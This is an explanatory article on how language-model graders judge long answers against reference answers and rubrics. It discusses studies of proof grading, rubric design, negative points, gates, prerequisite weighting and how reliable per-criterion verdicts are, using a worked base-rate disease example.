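In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models pass or fail competition proofs and found two common ways in which flawed proofs get through. In one, the grader repeats the false step while rechecking the argument and approves the proof. In the other, the grader fills a gap with its own argument and continues as if the proof had contained it. Gemini did something similar when a student wrote "By the Law of Cosines, a = b = c = 3" without any working. It gave full marks, treating the phrase as implying that the student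 had done the calculation, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. The physics teaching assistants also tended to give credit for work that students hadn't shown.

Graders catch more errors when they look for them in several different ways. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, each with its own approach. With one, the grader repairs the proof and then fails it if the repairs weren't trivial, which makes use of the grader's habit of filling gaps. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the prompts led the grader to the right error. The strictest prompt alone did so for 108. These figures overstate how well the prompts work, because the search had tuned them on the same 140 proofs and another model had identified the errors.

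Strict prompts can also make graders reject correct proofs. Some of the 12 prompts rejected many of them, up to 37%, and a step-by-step prompt from earlier research also pushed graders in this direction. In a long proof, even rare grading errors add up. If a grader wrongly objects to 2% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 verdicts from a more balanced set of prompts and accepted a proof if at least 8 were favourable. For Qwen3.5-35B, this raised the average of the acceptance rate for correct proofs and the rejection rate for flawed ones from 75.5% to 85.2% on the ProofGrader study's proofs.

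None of this would have corrected the trigonometry mark, since Gemini had already found the mistake. When Mao and colleagues prompted Gemini to verify every step before scoring, the share of scores at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. That fits the idea that failure to detect errors wasn't the main problem. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the prompt also told Gemini to check whether the steps after an error were consistent with it, which may have encouraged more credit for those steps.

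The original prompt was ambiguous too. The grader was supposed to give the highest score on the reference's running total that the student had properly reached, which supports the expert's 2 out of 14. But the grader was also supposed to award partial credit and reward correct reasoning. Many teachers give points for sound work after a mistake, and one who followed this prompt might have given more than 2. How many points an error should lose is partly a convention, which the grader can't know unless somebody states it.

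When a grader finds an error but deducts too little for it, the remedy is therefore to state the penalty in advance, as the marking scheme for the polynomial problem does with its limits of 5 and 3 points. A tester can find out which remedy is needed by asking the grader to list the errors before it scores and comparing the list with an expert's. A better scoring rule won't help if the decisive error is missing from the grader's list, and a second search for errors won't help if the error is listed but the score is still high.

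Some cases fall in between, as when ProofGrader mistook a false claim for one that merely lacked a justification. It found the right place in the proof but misidentified the error. A rule that deducts more points for false claims than for missing justifications would have no effect until the grader could tell them apart, so such cases probably need a better check first.

### When the human proof does more than the question asks

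A grader can also treat a difference from the reference as decisive when it doesn't matter. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. A model judge then compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and looked for errors. Two of the researchers reviewed the 29 proofs that the judge had failed, and they confirmed the errors in 26 and overturned the judge's verdict on the other three.

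All three were proofs of Propositions 9 and 10 of Book IX. Proposition 9 is about geometric sequences that start at 1, such as 1, 4, 16, 64. If the number after 1 is a square, all the later ones are squares too. The statements in the experiment mentioned only squares, and Claude proved them as stated. Heath's proofs also deal with cubes, and the judge marked the omission of that case from Claude's proofs as an error.

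The judge had instructions to check that a proof covered every required case. It apparently took the list of cases from the reference when it should have taken it from the question. The same mistake could easily happen with other long answers, because people who write reference answers often add something useful that the question didn't ask for. In the disease example, if the reference also recommended a second test, a grader might mark down a good answer of 17% for leaving that out.

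The mistake was rare in this study. If all the proofs that the judge passed were correct, it wrongly failed 3 of about 1,370 correct proofs, or 0.2%. Its instructions to presume that a proof was valid and to fail it only for specific kinds of defect probably helped. The study provides much less evidence about how often the judge passed flawed proofs, because the two researchers checked only 18 of the proofs it had passed.

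A low rate matters because correct proofs often differ from the human ones. By the judge's classification, 27% of Claude Opus 4.6's final proofs took a genuinely different route from Heath's, and fewer than 5% used exactly the same earlier results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, took a different route in 35% of its proofs. For Proposition 18 of Book V, Heath argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while Claude works directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs share no cited results, so a grader that rewarded overlap with Heath would give Claude's proof no credit.

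### The same idea in different words

It is harder to say what two texts have in common when the writing is less formal. Two teachers can recommend the same revision to an essay in different words, or use similar words to recommend different revisions. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, tested whether automatic similarity measures agree with experts about what such texts have in common.

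The study used comments on pupils' reasoning in maths lessons and feedback on essays, both written by teachers and by models. Seventeen experts saw three comments on the same lesson or essay at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others. They compared the maths comments by their claims about the pupils' understanding and the essay feedback by the changes requested. The experts made about 1,100 such choices. Picking the odd one out is easier than rating similarity on a scale.

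The table shows how far each method was from the experts' choices, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Maths comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing each text with equal probability | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Cosine similarity, OpenAI's ada | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On the maths comments, word overlap and cosine similarity did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though. GPT-4.1 could name the odd one out directly, while Nam and colleagues had to convert the other methods' similarity scores into probabilities, and their formula keeps those probabilities close together. Suppose two comments have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.6 with the third. The third is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 43%. If the experts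 all chose it, the method would still score 0.59, which is worse than GPT-4.1's average. So the similarity scores may still contain information about ideas, despite these results.

A smaller test by Nam and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They took the two maths comments that the similarity measures had placed furthest from the rest and rewrote them in a more formal style without changing their content. Cosine similarity, calculated with five models, rose by between 17% and 82%. GPT-4.1's scores rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. Two comments are a very small sample, but a change of style alone shouldn't affect a measure of ideas as much as it affected cosine similarity.

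Model graders are therefore the better choice for comparing long, open-ended answers with a reference, but they are far from reliable. On the sets of maths comments that experts found easy, GPT-4.1 chose the same odd one out as most of the experts 71% of the time. On the hard sets it did so 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

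## Writing a rubric that puts the decisive points first

Gemini gave 11 points to a trigonometry solution worth 2. It had found the student's mistake but had no clear instruction on how many points to deduct. A rubric can specify the deduction before grading starts. But it can also make grading worse if it awards points for matching the reference's wording and layout.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides rubrics into holistic, analytic and atomic. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each quality, and an atomic rubric produces yes-or-no verdicts. Atomic criteria are best for catching decisive errors. A grader that has to mark whether a calculation uses the 1% prevalence can't let good style offset a missing prevalence, as it could if it were rating accuracy from 1 to 5.

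### From a reference to a list of criteria

The rubric's author first needs to separate what every right answer must contain from what this reference happens to contain. For each part of the reference, the author can ask whether an answer could be right without it. In the disease example, Candidate B is right without naming Bayes' theorem or writing a fraction, so the rubric shouldn't require either. It should require taking the prevalence into account, because no answer can be right without doing so. It helps to have two or three right answers that look different, because with only one, the author can easily mistake an incidental feature for a requirement.

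Experts make this mistake too. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three of the criteria for a question from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the person to see a professional if symptoms such as headaches or tingling get worse. The suggestion about calls is sensible, but many good answers wouldn't include it.

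Next, each remaining point becomes a criterion that a grader can answer yes or no. "Handles the base rate correctly" is too vague, because a grader could say yes to Candidate A for having the right kind of fraction. "Uses the 1% prevalence in the calculation, either as a probability or as a number of people" is much harder to misread. The criterion for the result should include the acceptable alternatives listed with the reference.

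*PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, has sensible rules for writing criteria. It avoids partial credit where it can and states every criterion as a complete sentence, so that each one makes sense on its own. It also tries out the criteria on several AI-written answers to each question, which is an easy way to find out whether they are clear.

The rubric also needs criteria for errors that must not occur. For the disease question, one could be "States or implies that someone who tests positive probably has the disease", with negative points. Omissions need more care. The HealthBench criterion about professional help begins "Does not advise", so the grader has to answer yes when the advice is missing, and that yes takes points away. Model graders tend to check what is present and overlook what is absent, so it is safer to give points for "Advises seeing a professional if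 symptoms get worse".

A rubric also needs to allow credit for other valid routes. For a question with a checkable result, it is usually enough to write the criteria about facts and intermediate results and leave out the method. Proofs are harder, because a scheme that reserves 2 points for a counting argument denies those points to a solver whose valid proof doesn't use counting. One solution is to state at the top that any complete and valid proof gets full marks, and to use the detailed scheme only for incomplete proofs. Another is to write a separate scheme for each known route.

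Finally, the author decides which criteria are decisive. For each criterion, the author can imagine an answer that fails only that one. If nobody could safely use that answer, the criterion is decisive, and its penalty should be large enough that the other points can't make up for it. How large that is depends on the scoring rule.

### A scored example

Suppose a tester skips the first step and copies six criteria for the disease question from the reference answer. This rubric is invented, but real ones have similar faults. The last two columns give two possible sets of weights.

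| Criterion | Candidate A (95%, wrong) | Candidate B (1 in 6, right) | Weights, theorem first | Weights, result first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names Bayes' theorem | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| 2. States which probability it is calculating | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Writes the calculation as a fraction | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Uses the 99% sensitivity and the 5% false-positive rate | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
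| 5. Uses the 1% prevalence | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Reaches about 17%, or 1 in 6 | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |

In the formulas below, *m* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the criterion's weight, *n* is the number of criteria, and Σ means the sum over all criteria.

| Scoring rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | Σ*m* / *n* | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, theorem first | Σ*wm* / Σ*w* | 0.60 | 0.50 |
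| Weighted sum, result first | Σ*wm* / Σ*w* | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Negative points (equal weights, plus a criterion worth −5) | Σ*wm* / Σ(positive *w*) | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| Severity-weighted errors (lower is better) | Σ(severity × number of errors) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal sum with a gate on the result | Σ*m* / *n* if criterion 6 is met, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If all criteria count equally, the wrong answer outscores the right one by four to three, and both pass if the pass mark is half the points. Both answers meet criterion 4, so weights can reverse the order only if criteria 5 and 6 together are worth more than criteria 1, 2 and 3 together. An author who later adds more criteria about presentation could easily upset that balance without noticing.

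Improving the criteria helps more here than improving the scoring rule. If the tester deletes the first three criteria, which only describe the reference's style, and weights the rest equally, A scores 0.33 and B scores 1.00. But A still gets a third of the points even though it would badly mislead a patient, so a stricter rule may also be justified.

### Negative points and error counts

HealthBench criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative ones, divided by the most points it could have earned. In the disease example, a criterion worth −5 for implying that the patient is probably ill lowers A's score from 4 out of 6 to −1 out of 6. Any penalty over 1 point would put A behind B.

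The actual weights for the neck-pain question show how this can go wrong. On the three criteria above, an answer with good posture advice and the tip about calls, but no warning about worsening symptoms, scores (9 + 6 − 5) / 15 = 0.67. An answer with the posture advice and the warning, but not the tip, scores 9 / 15 = 0.60. The answer without the safety warning scores higher because the tip, a detail the physician had in mind, is worth more than the warning. The full rubric may have other criteria that change this order.

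Testers also need to know whether the floor of zero applies to each answer's score or only to the average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* allows negative scores for single answers and limits only the average to between 0 and 1. It attributes this to the official procedure. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Two answers that score −0.5 and 0.5 average 0 under the first method and 0.25 under the second, so the second method hides how bad the worst answers are.

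A penalty for errors can be too small to change which answer scores higher. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria in a category. In three of its categories, an answer gets full credit for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it, nothing for leaving it out, and minus half for getting it wrong. Treating an error as worse than an omission is sensible. But if a grader applied this rule to the six-criterion rubric and counted A's missing prevalence as an omission and its result as an error, A would still outscore B, 58 points to 50.

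Translation has a scheme that starts from the errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, annotators mark every error in a translation and rate its severity. The score is a weighted count, with, for example, 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one:

penalty = 1 × minor errors + 5 × major errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which scores a translation by counting its errors and weighting them by severity, suits the problem well because an answer earns nothing for looking like the reference. But six minor errors still count for more than one major error, so a clumsy but accurate translation can score worse than a fluent one that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Graders also have to count missing content as an error, or an empty answer would get a perfect score.

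### Gates and what they cost

A *gate* is a criterion whose failure caps or zeroes the whole score, whatever the other criteria give. If *S* is the score from the other rules and *c* is the cap, then:

final score = *S* if the answer meets the gate, otherwise the lower of *S* and *c*

With *c* = 0 and the gate on criterion 6, A scores 0 and B keeps its 0.50. If the pass mark is half the points, A fails and B passes. Unlike a weight, a gate keeps its effect no matter how many other criteria the rubric includes.

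Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* that a model may apply a rule in its prompt, such as "cap the score at 2 if the answer is unsafe", inconsistently or in the wrong order. In their system, a model first turns the rubric into a small program without seeing any answers. The grader then judges each criterion, and the program combines the verdicts and applies the caps. For example, it can combine accuracy and completeness into one score, then cap that score if the answer fails on safety.

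The program also records each step, so a tester can see which gate lowered a score. An automatic check rejects programs that can't run, but it doesn't verify that they do what the rubric's author intended. If the rubric has only one or two gates, a tester can avoid that risk by writing the few lines of code by hand.

A gate increases the effect of a grader's mistakes on the score. Suppose the grader doesn't notice that B's "1 in 6" is about 17% and answers no to criterion 6. B's score under the equal sum falls from 0.50 to 0.33 without a gate, but to 0 with one. The difference is larger with the shorter rubric of criteria 4, 5 and 6, where B would drop from 1.00 to 0.67 and still pass without the gate, but would drop to 0 with it.

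False rejects add up over several gates. If each gate wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and the mistakes are independent, three gates reject about 14%. A gate also doesn't always prevent false accepts. If the grader mistakenly accepts A's result, A passes the gate and gets 5 points out of 6. An answer that reaches 17% by faulty reasoning also passes a gate that checks only the result.

So it is best to use few gates, and only on points that a grader can check reliably. Where partial credit makes sense, capping the score is gentler than giving a zero. As with short answers that don't match the reference, a person or a second grader should check every answer that fails a gate before the zero counts.

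### Making credit depend on other criteria

As a compromise between a gate and a plain sum, a rubric can give credit for one criterion only to the extent that the answer meets another criterion on which the first depends. For example, an answer to the disease question would earn little credit for setting up the fraction if the fraction leaves out the prevalence.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed a system called GEAR for this. The grader first gives each criterion a score *p* between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer meets it. GEAR then reduces that score for every prerequisite that looks unmet:

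*q* = *p* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × λ] × (one such bracket for each further prerequisite)

Here *q* is the adjusted score, *r* is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its prerequisite is definitely unmet. Lv and colleagues use λ = 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. They use λ = 0 for a third kind of link, for criteria that apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. The final score is the weighted sum with *q* in place of *m*. This is the ordinary sum if every λ is 1. If λ is 0 and verdicts are yes-or-no, the prerequisites become gates for the criteria that depend on them.

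In the six-criterion example, the tester could make criterion 5, the prevalence, a strong prerequisite for criteria 1, 3 and 4. A then gets 0.2 points for each of those three and 1 point for criterion 2, for a total of 1.6 out of 6, or 0.27. B's score stays at 0.50. If the grader were only 50% sure that B had used the prevalence, B would get 0.6 points for criterion 4, 0.5 for criterion 5 and 1 for criterion 6, for a total of 2.1 out of 6, or 0.35, which is still higher than A's score.

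Lv and colleagues mainly tested GEAR as a training signal. They trained small models to score well on rubrics for medicine, writing and law, and had a separate model evaluate the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 66.4 after training with a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. These scores measure the quality of the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the scoring rules mark individual answers correctly.

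In a smaller but more relevant check, people labelled 300 cases by whether the answer really met the prerequisite. When it did, hard gates kept only 23% of the deserved credit, while GEAR kept 65%. The grader had presumably wrongly judged many prerequisites unmet. This supports the worry about gates, although GEAR also withheld about a third of the deserved credit.

Most testers could begin with a simpler method, which is to write the prerequisite into the text of each dependent criterion and use a plain sum. When Lv and colleagues tried this, the average score over two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so rewording alone gave more than half of GEAR's gain. For the disease question, criterion 3 would become "Writes the calculation as a fraction that includes the 1% prevalence", and A would no longer meet it.

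### Deriving a rubric from several solutions

Writing a rubric by hand for every question takes a lot of expert time, so several groups have tried to automate it. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for grading competition proofs that addresses the problem of different valid routes. The system starts from many reference solutions to the same problem, which the researchers collected from the Art of Problem Solving forum, and has a model carry out five steps.

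1. The model reduces each reference solution to between two and five main ideas and groups solutions that have the same ideas in the same order.
2. It does the same to the candidate proof and finds the group that matches it best, looking first at how many opening steps they share.
3. It breaks the chosen reference solution into its main steps and smaller sub-steps, and explains why each main step matters.
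4. It divides 7 points among the main steps and sets deductions for missing sub-steps.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate proof, both directly and by finding contradictions with the reference, and then applies the rubric.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the candidate proof, so the system can do them once and reuse the results. Two variants assign points differently. One gives more points to proof steps that are harder to think of. The other gives points for *milestones*, so a proof earns credit when it establishes the same intermediate statement as the reference or an equivalent one. Milestones suit unusual proofs better because they depend less on the route a proof takes.

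Mahdavi and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, on AI-written proofs for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and its American counterpart. On a 7-point scale, the average error was 2.32 with no reference and 2.27 with the best-matching reference but no rubric. It fell to 1.49 with the basic five-step system and 1.26 with milestones. As in the ProofGrader study, the marking scheme reduced the error much more than the reference did.

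The method has two weaknesses that matter for decisive errors. The matching step must choose an existing group even when none of them contains the candidate's approach, so a new proof would be graded with a rubric for a different proof and could be wrongly rejected. The prompt for the first step also keeps any forum post that attempts the problem, even if it may be incorrect, and prefers short posts as the representative of each group. Because the last step treats a contradiction with the reference as an error in the candidate, someone should check the representative solutions before the system writes rubrics from them.

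### Finding criteria where attempts differ

A rubric can look complete until somebody tries it on real answers. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The obvious rubric checks that the column exists, the totals are right and nothing else has changed. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers. Both get full marks, although the fixed numbers will be wrong as soon as somebody edits the data.

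RubricCraft, the system they built, looks for such differences. Models first make one or more attempts at the task, preferably with different models and settings. A grader judges every attempt on every criterion and has to give its evidence. Another model then compares the attempts and looks for four kinds of fault in the rubric:

- a criterion that good attempts fail, which is probably unfair
- an important difference between attempts that no criterion covers
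- a criterion on which every attempt gets the same verdict
- a criterion that the grader can't decide from the evidence

Another model rewrites the faulty criteria, and the process repeats until the rubric passes its checks or a limit on the number of rounds is reached. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting criteria just because every attempt meets them, since one may be a necessary safety requirement. The same warning applies to decisive points in general. If all the sample answers to the disease question happened to use the prevalence, the criterion requiring it would look useless even though it is the most important one.

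A test of RubricCraft used spreadsheet tasks, where a program could compare the cells in each output with a reference workbook. The baseline was a simple rubric that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. Of 312 wrong outputs, graders passed 29.5% with RubricCraft's rubrics and 42.6% with the simple ones. Of the 190 outputs that the program accepted, graders failed none with RubricCraft's rubrics and 2.6% with the simple ones.

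RubricCraft had only one attempt per task in that test, so those figures don't show that comparing attempts works. Its first drafts, before any repair, did about as well as the final rubrics. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to a better prompt for writing rubrics and to the information the rubric writer had, which included the differences between the original workbook and the reference solution. A rubric writer who can see what the reference changed will write more precise criteria.

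A second test, which compared attempts by three models, led to rubric repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no fault. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so it is worth checking a reference when several models disagree with it.

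But some repairs changed the rubric to allow a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can reveal an error only if at least one attempt avoids it. If every model left the prevalence out of the disease calculation, they would all answer 95%, and the system might flag the criterion requiring 17% as unfair. Removing a criterion for a decisive point should require an expert's approval, not just agreement among models.

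### Decisive criteria that never reach the final list

A model can also generate the right criterion and then discard it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studied rubrics for legal work on business deals, such as a memo that reviews a supplier's contract and financial documents. Its system searches the documents in several ways, for instance clause by clause or by following one company through all the files. This produced 336 to 478 criteria for each of the four test tasks, far more than a grader could use. Experts had written 58 to 73 for each.

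The full pools covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. When the system picked its best 60 criteria, coverage dropped to 34.9%. A selector with access to the experts' rubric would have kept coverage at 87.6% with 60 criteria, so almost all the loss came from poor selection.

The reason is probably the ranking method. The system ranks a criterion higher if it closely resembles others in the pool, on the theory that recurring points matter. This favours common points and several versions of the same point. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that a rare but important requirement may rank low. They give an example of a criterion that could suffer, which concerns a report that mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million when the supporting schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. Only a search that compares the two documents would find this discrepancy, so the criterion may appear in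 the pool just once.

The study counts all of the experts' criteria equally, so it doesn't show whether decisive criteria get lost more often than others. A model also decided which criteria were equivalent, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Still, the gap is so large that a tester shouldn't trust an automatic shortlist to contain the decisive points. Having a model prune the list gave a worse balance of coverage and relevance than keeping everything. It is safer to have an expert pick the decisive criteria from the whole pool first, and then fill the remaining places automatically with criteria that add something new.

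### Judging one criterion at a time

A grader can judge the criteria in a finished rubric together or separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a free software tool of the same name that sends each criterion to the model in its own request, to stop one verdict from influencing another. A grader that has just credited Candidate A for naming Bayes' theorem might otherwise be more inclined to accept the candidate's result. Six criteria require six requests per answer, though the tool can send them at the same time.

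The model has to explain each verdict. It can mark a criterion "met" or "unmet", or reply that it cannot assess it. For that last case, the tester chooses in advance whether the tool skips the criterion, gives it zero, gives partial credit or treats it as failed.

This choice is important for decisive criteria. In most of their own tests, Rao and Callison-Burch skipped criteria the grader couldn't assess, which removes them from both the points earned and the points available. If a grader couldn't assess criterion 6 for Candidate A, A's score would rise from 4 out of 6 to 4 out of 5. If it couldn't assess criterion 5 either, A would get 4 out of 4, a perfect score for a wrong answer. Skipping is reasonable for minor points, but when a grader can't decide a gate or another decisive criterion, a person should grade the answer.

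Separate verdicts also let a tester measure how reliably the grader judges each criterion before making it a gate. On college chemistry exam answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human markers on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this kind of marking reached 86.8%. At these levels of agreement, a gate on an average criterion would often give the wrong result. The tester should compare the grader's verdicts with human ones separately for each decisive criterion, including on right answers that look nothing like the reference.

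## Whether rubrics reduce grading errors

The best evidence that rubrics reduce grading errors comes from the ProofGrader study, where all six graders were more accurate with a marking scheme than without any guidance. Several recent studies of rubrics don't make that comparison, because they give every grader some kind of rubric and vary the model, the wording or the number of criteria per request. They are therefore more useful for deciding how to apply a rubric than whether to use one.

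In most of these studies, the graders had no reference answer, but a rubric criterion can contain the same information. For example, the criterion "Reaches about 17%, or 1 in 6" gives the grader the answer to the disease question as clearly as a model solution would.

### What RAND's comparison measured

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of them now old. Experts had scored four sets of material:

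- 235 argumentative school essays, on a scale from 1 to 6
- 48 long answers about biology techniques, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items
- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, on a scale from 0 to 6
- 596 replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench test, scored from 0 to 3 by how many of three people judged that the model had complied

In the simplest method, "single rubric", the grader receives the whole rubric in one request and returns one score. Dev and colleagues report that it cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. They measured error as the distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

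The baseline graders had the same rubrics as GPT-4.1 but were weaker models. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.346 for Prometheus 1, an older open model that its developers had trained to grade. On the DNA orders, GPT-4.1's error was 0.038, compared with 0.129 for GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper model from the same family. Dev and colleagues think Prometheus did badly mainly because its underlying model was old and weak. No grader worked without a rubric, so the differences in error of 9 to 25 points measure the benefit of a better grader rather than the effect of adding a rubric.

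Prometheus was also the only grader given a reference answer, because its prompt format requires an example that would earn the top score. It performed worst, but we can't attribute that to the reference answer because the model was different too.

The comparison is more informative about elaborate methods. In one, a model split the rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 AI-written examples. This increased the error of all five graders on both the essays and HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. Whether a reply complies with a harmful request is close to a single yes-or-no question, and splitting it into nine weighted parts probably creates many ways for a reply to get a middling score.

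Two other methods rewrote the instructions automatically. One had a model expand the rubric with a grader persona, decision steps and examples, and the other searched for better wording. After the search, four of the five graders had the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188, and identical statistics when compared with the baseline. The simplest explanation is that the new prompt made all four give the same scores, perhaps one score for everything. That looks more like a broken prompt than evidence that detailed rubrics are bad.

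Dev and colleagues recommend using the single rubric by default. This is sensible advice for anyone considering having a model rewrite an expert's rubric, but it doesn't show that the expert's rubric made the grades accurate.

They also gave the rubrics to six people without relevant expertise. Three administrative assistants graded the essays with an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.134 for GPT-4.1. Three research assistants graded the biology answers with an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1, but this difference was not significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. A rubric evidently doesn't enable non-experts to grade as well as experts, though three people per task is a very small sample.

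### How often graders misjudge a single criterion

An overall score can be roughly right even when several of the verdicts it is based on are wrong. Two recent benchmarks therefore test graders on one criterion at a time, without a reference answer. Both use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that the grader accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A grader that guesses at random would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

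*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders can tell if a reply follows a particular instruction, such as keeping to a format or playing a role. On the harder of its two sets, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, both barely better than guessing. On the easier set, GPT-4o scored 84.4%.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary error rates because Pan and colleagues deliberately kept difficult cases. They began with criteria on which four models disagreed when judging all of a reply's criteria at once. If the four then agreed when judging a criterion on its own, it went into the easy set. Otherwise, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and the criterion went into the hard set if both reached the same verdict.

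The labels are therefore the models' verdicts. Two people checked a sample of 160 and agreed with 85% of the labels, so some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, which isn't surprising because its verdicts helped define the labels.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because people labelled all 2,458 of its cases. Two groups worked independently, agreed on 90.4% of the labels and then resolved their differences. About two thirds of the cases are about long research reports, and the rest are about *trajectories*, the full records of what an AI agent did during a programming task. A trajectory averages about 49,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), roughly seven times the length of a report.

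The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the trajectories. Peng and colleagues also compared the original labels from the two groups of people with the final labels, and the groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5%. So the best models are about as reliable as trained people, but some small models are close to useless, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 51.6% on the reports.

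The graders made both false accepts and false rejects. In one false accept, a report had to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini accepted it because the report gave that period as its time frame, and missed older evidence in the text.

In another case, an answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure, although the answer met the criterion according to the human label. Peng and colleagues call this error "requirement expansion". It resembles the false rejections of short answers, except that the grader demands the wording of a criterion instead of a reference answer.

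Different graders made different mistakes. Among Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the trajectories. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's errors on a decisive criterion. Asking the same model again is less useful. If a grader gives the right verdict with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right with probability

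*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Taking a majority vote makes a grader more reliable on criteria it usually judges correctly and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. If each of three independent votes has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the majority is correct with probability of about 0.90. If each has a 0.3 probability, that falls to about 0.22. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on about 20% of the criteria for trajectories. Its overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

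Stricter instructions don't reliably help either. Telling graders to accept only explicit and complete fulfilment raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on trajectories by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### The whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time

Dev and colleagues found that putting the whole rubric in one request usually works best, while Pan and colleagues found that separate requests are more accurate. The two studies measured different things. In RAND's single-rubric method, the grader returns one overall score, and the error is how far that score is from the experts'. Pan and colleagues counted how many individual verdicts were right.

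Wrong verdicts on individual criteria can cancel out in the total score. Suppose an answer meets three of six criteria, and a grader wrongly accepts one criterion and wrongly rejects another. The total is still three, although two of the six verdicts are wrong. If the wrongly accepted criterion is the decisive one, the grader has missed the error that matters, and the total doesn't show it.

The verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the same request. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference* and compares each model's verdicts on the same criterion in separate and joint requests. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the two verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time, but they agreed on every criterion for only 36% of the answers.

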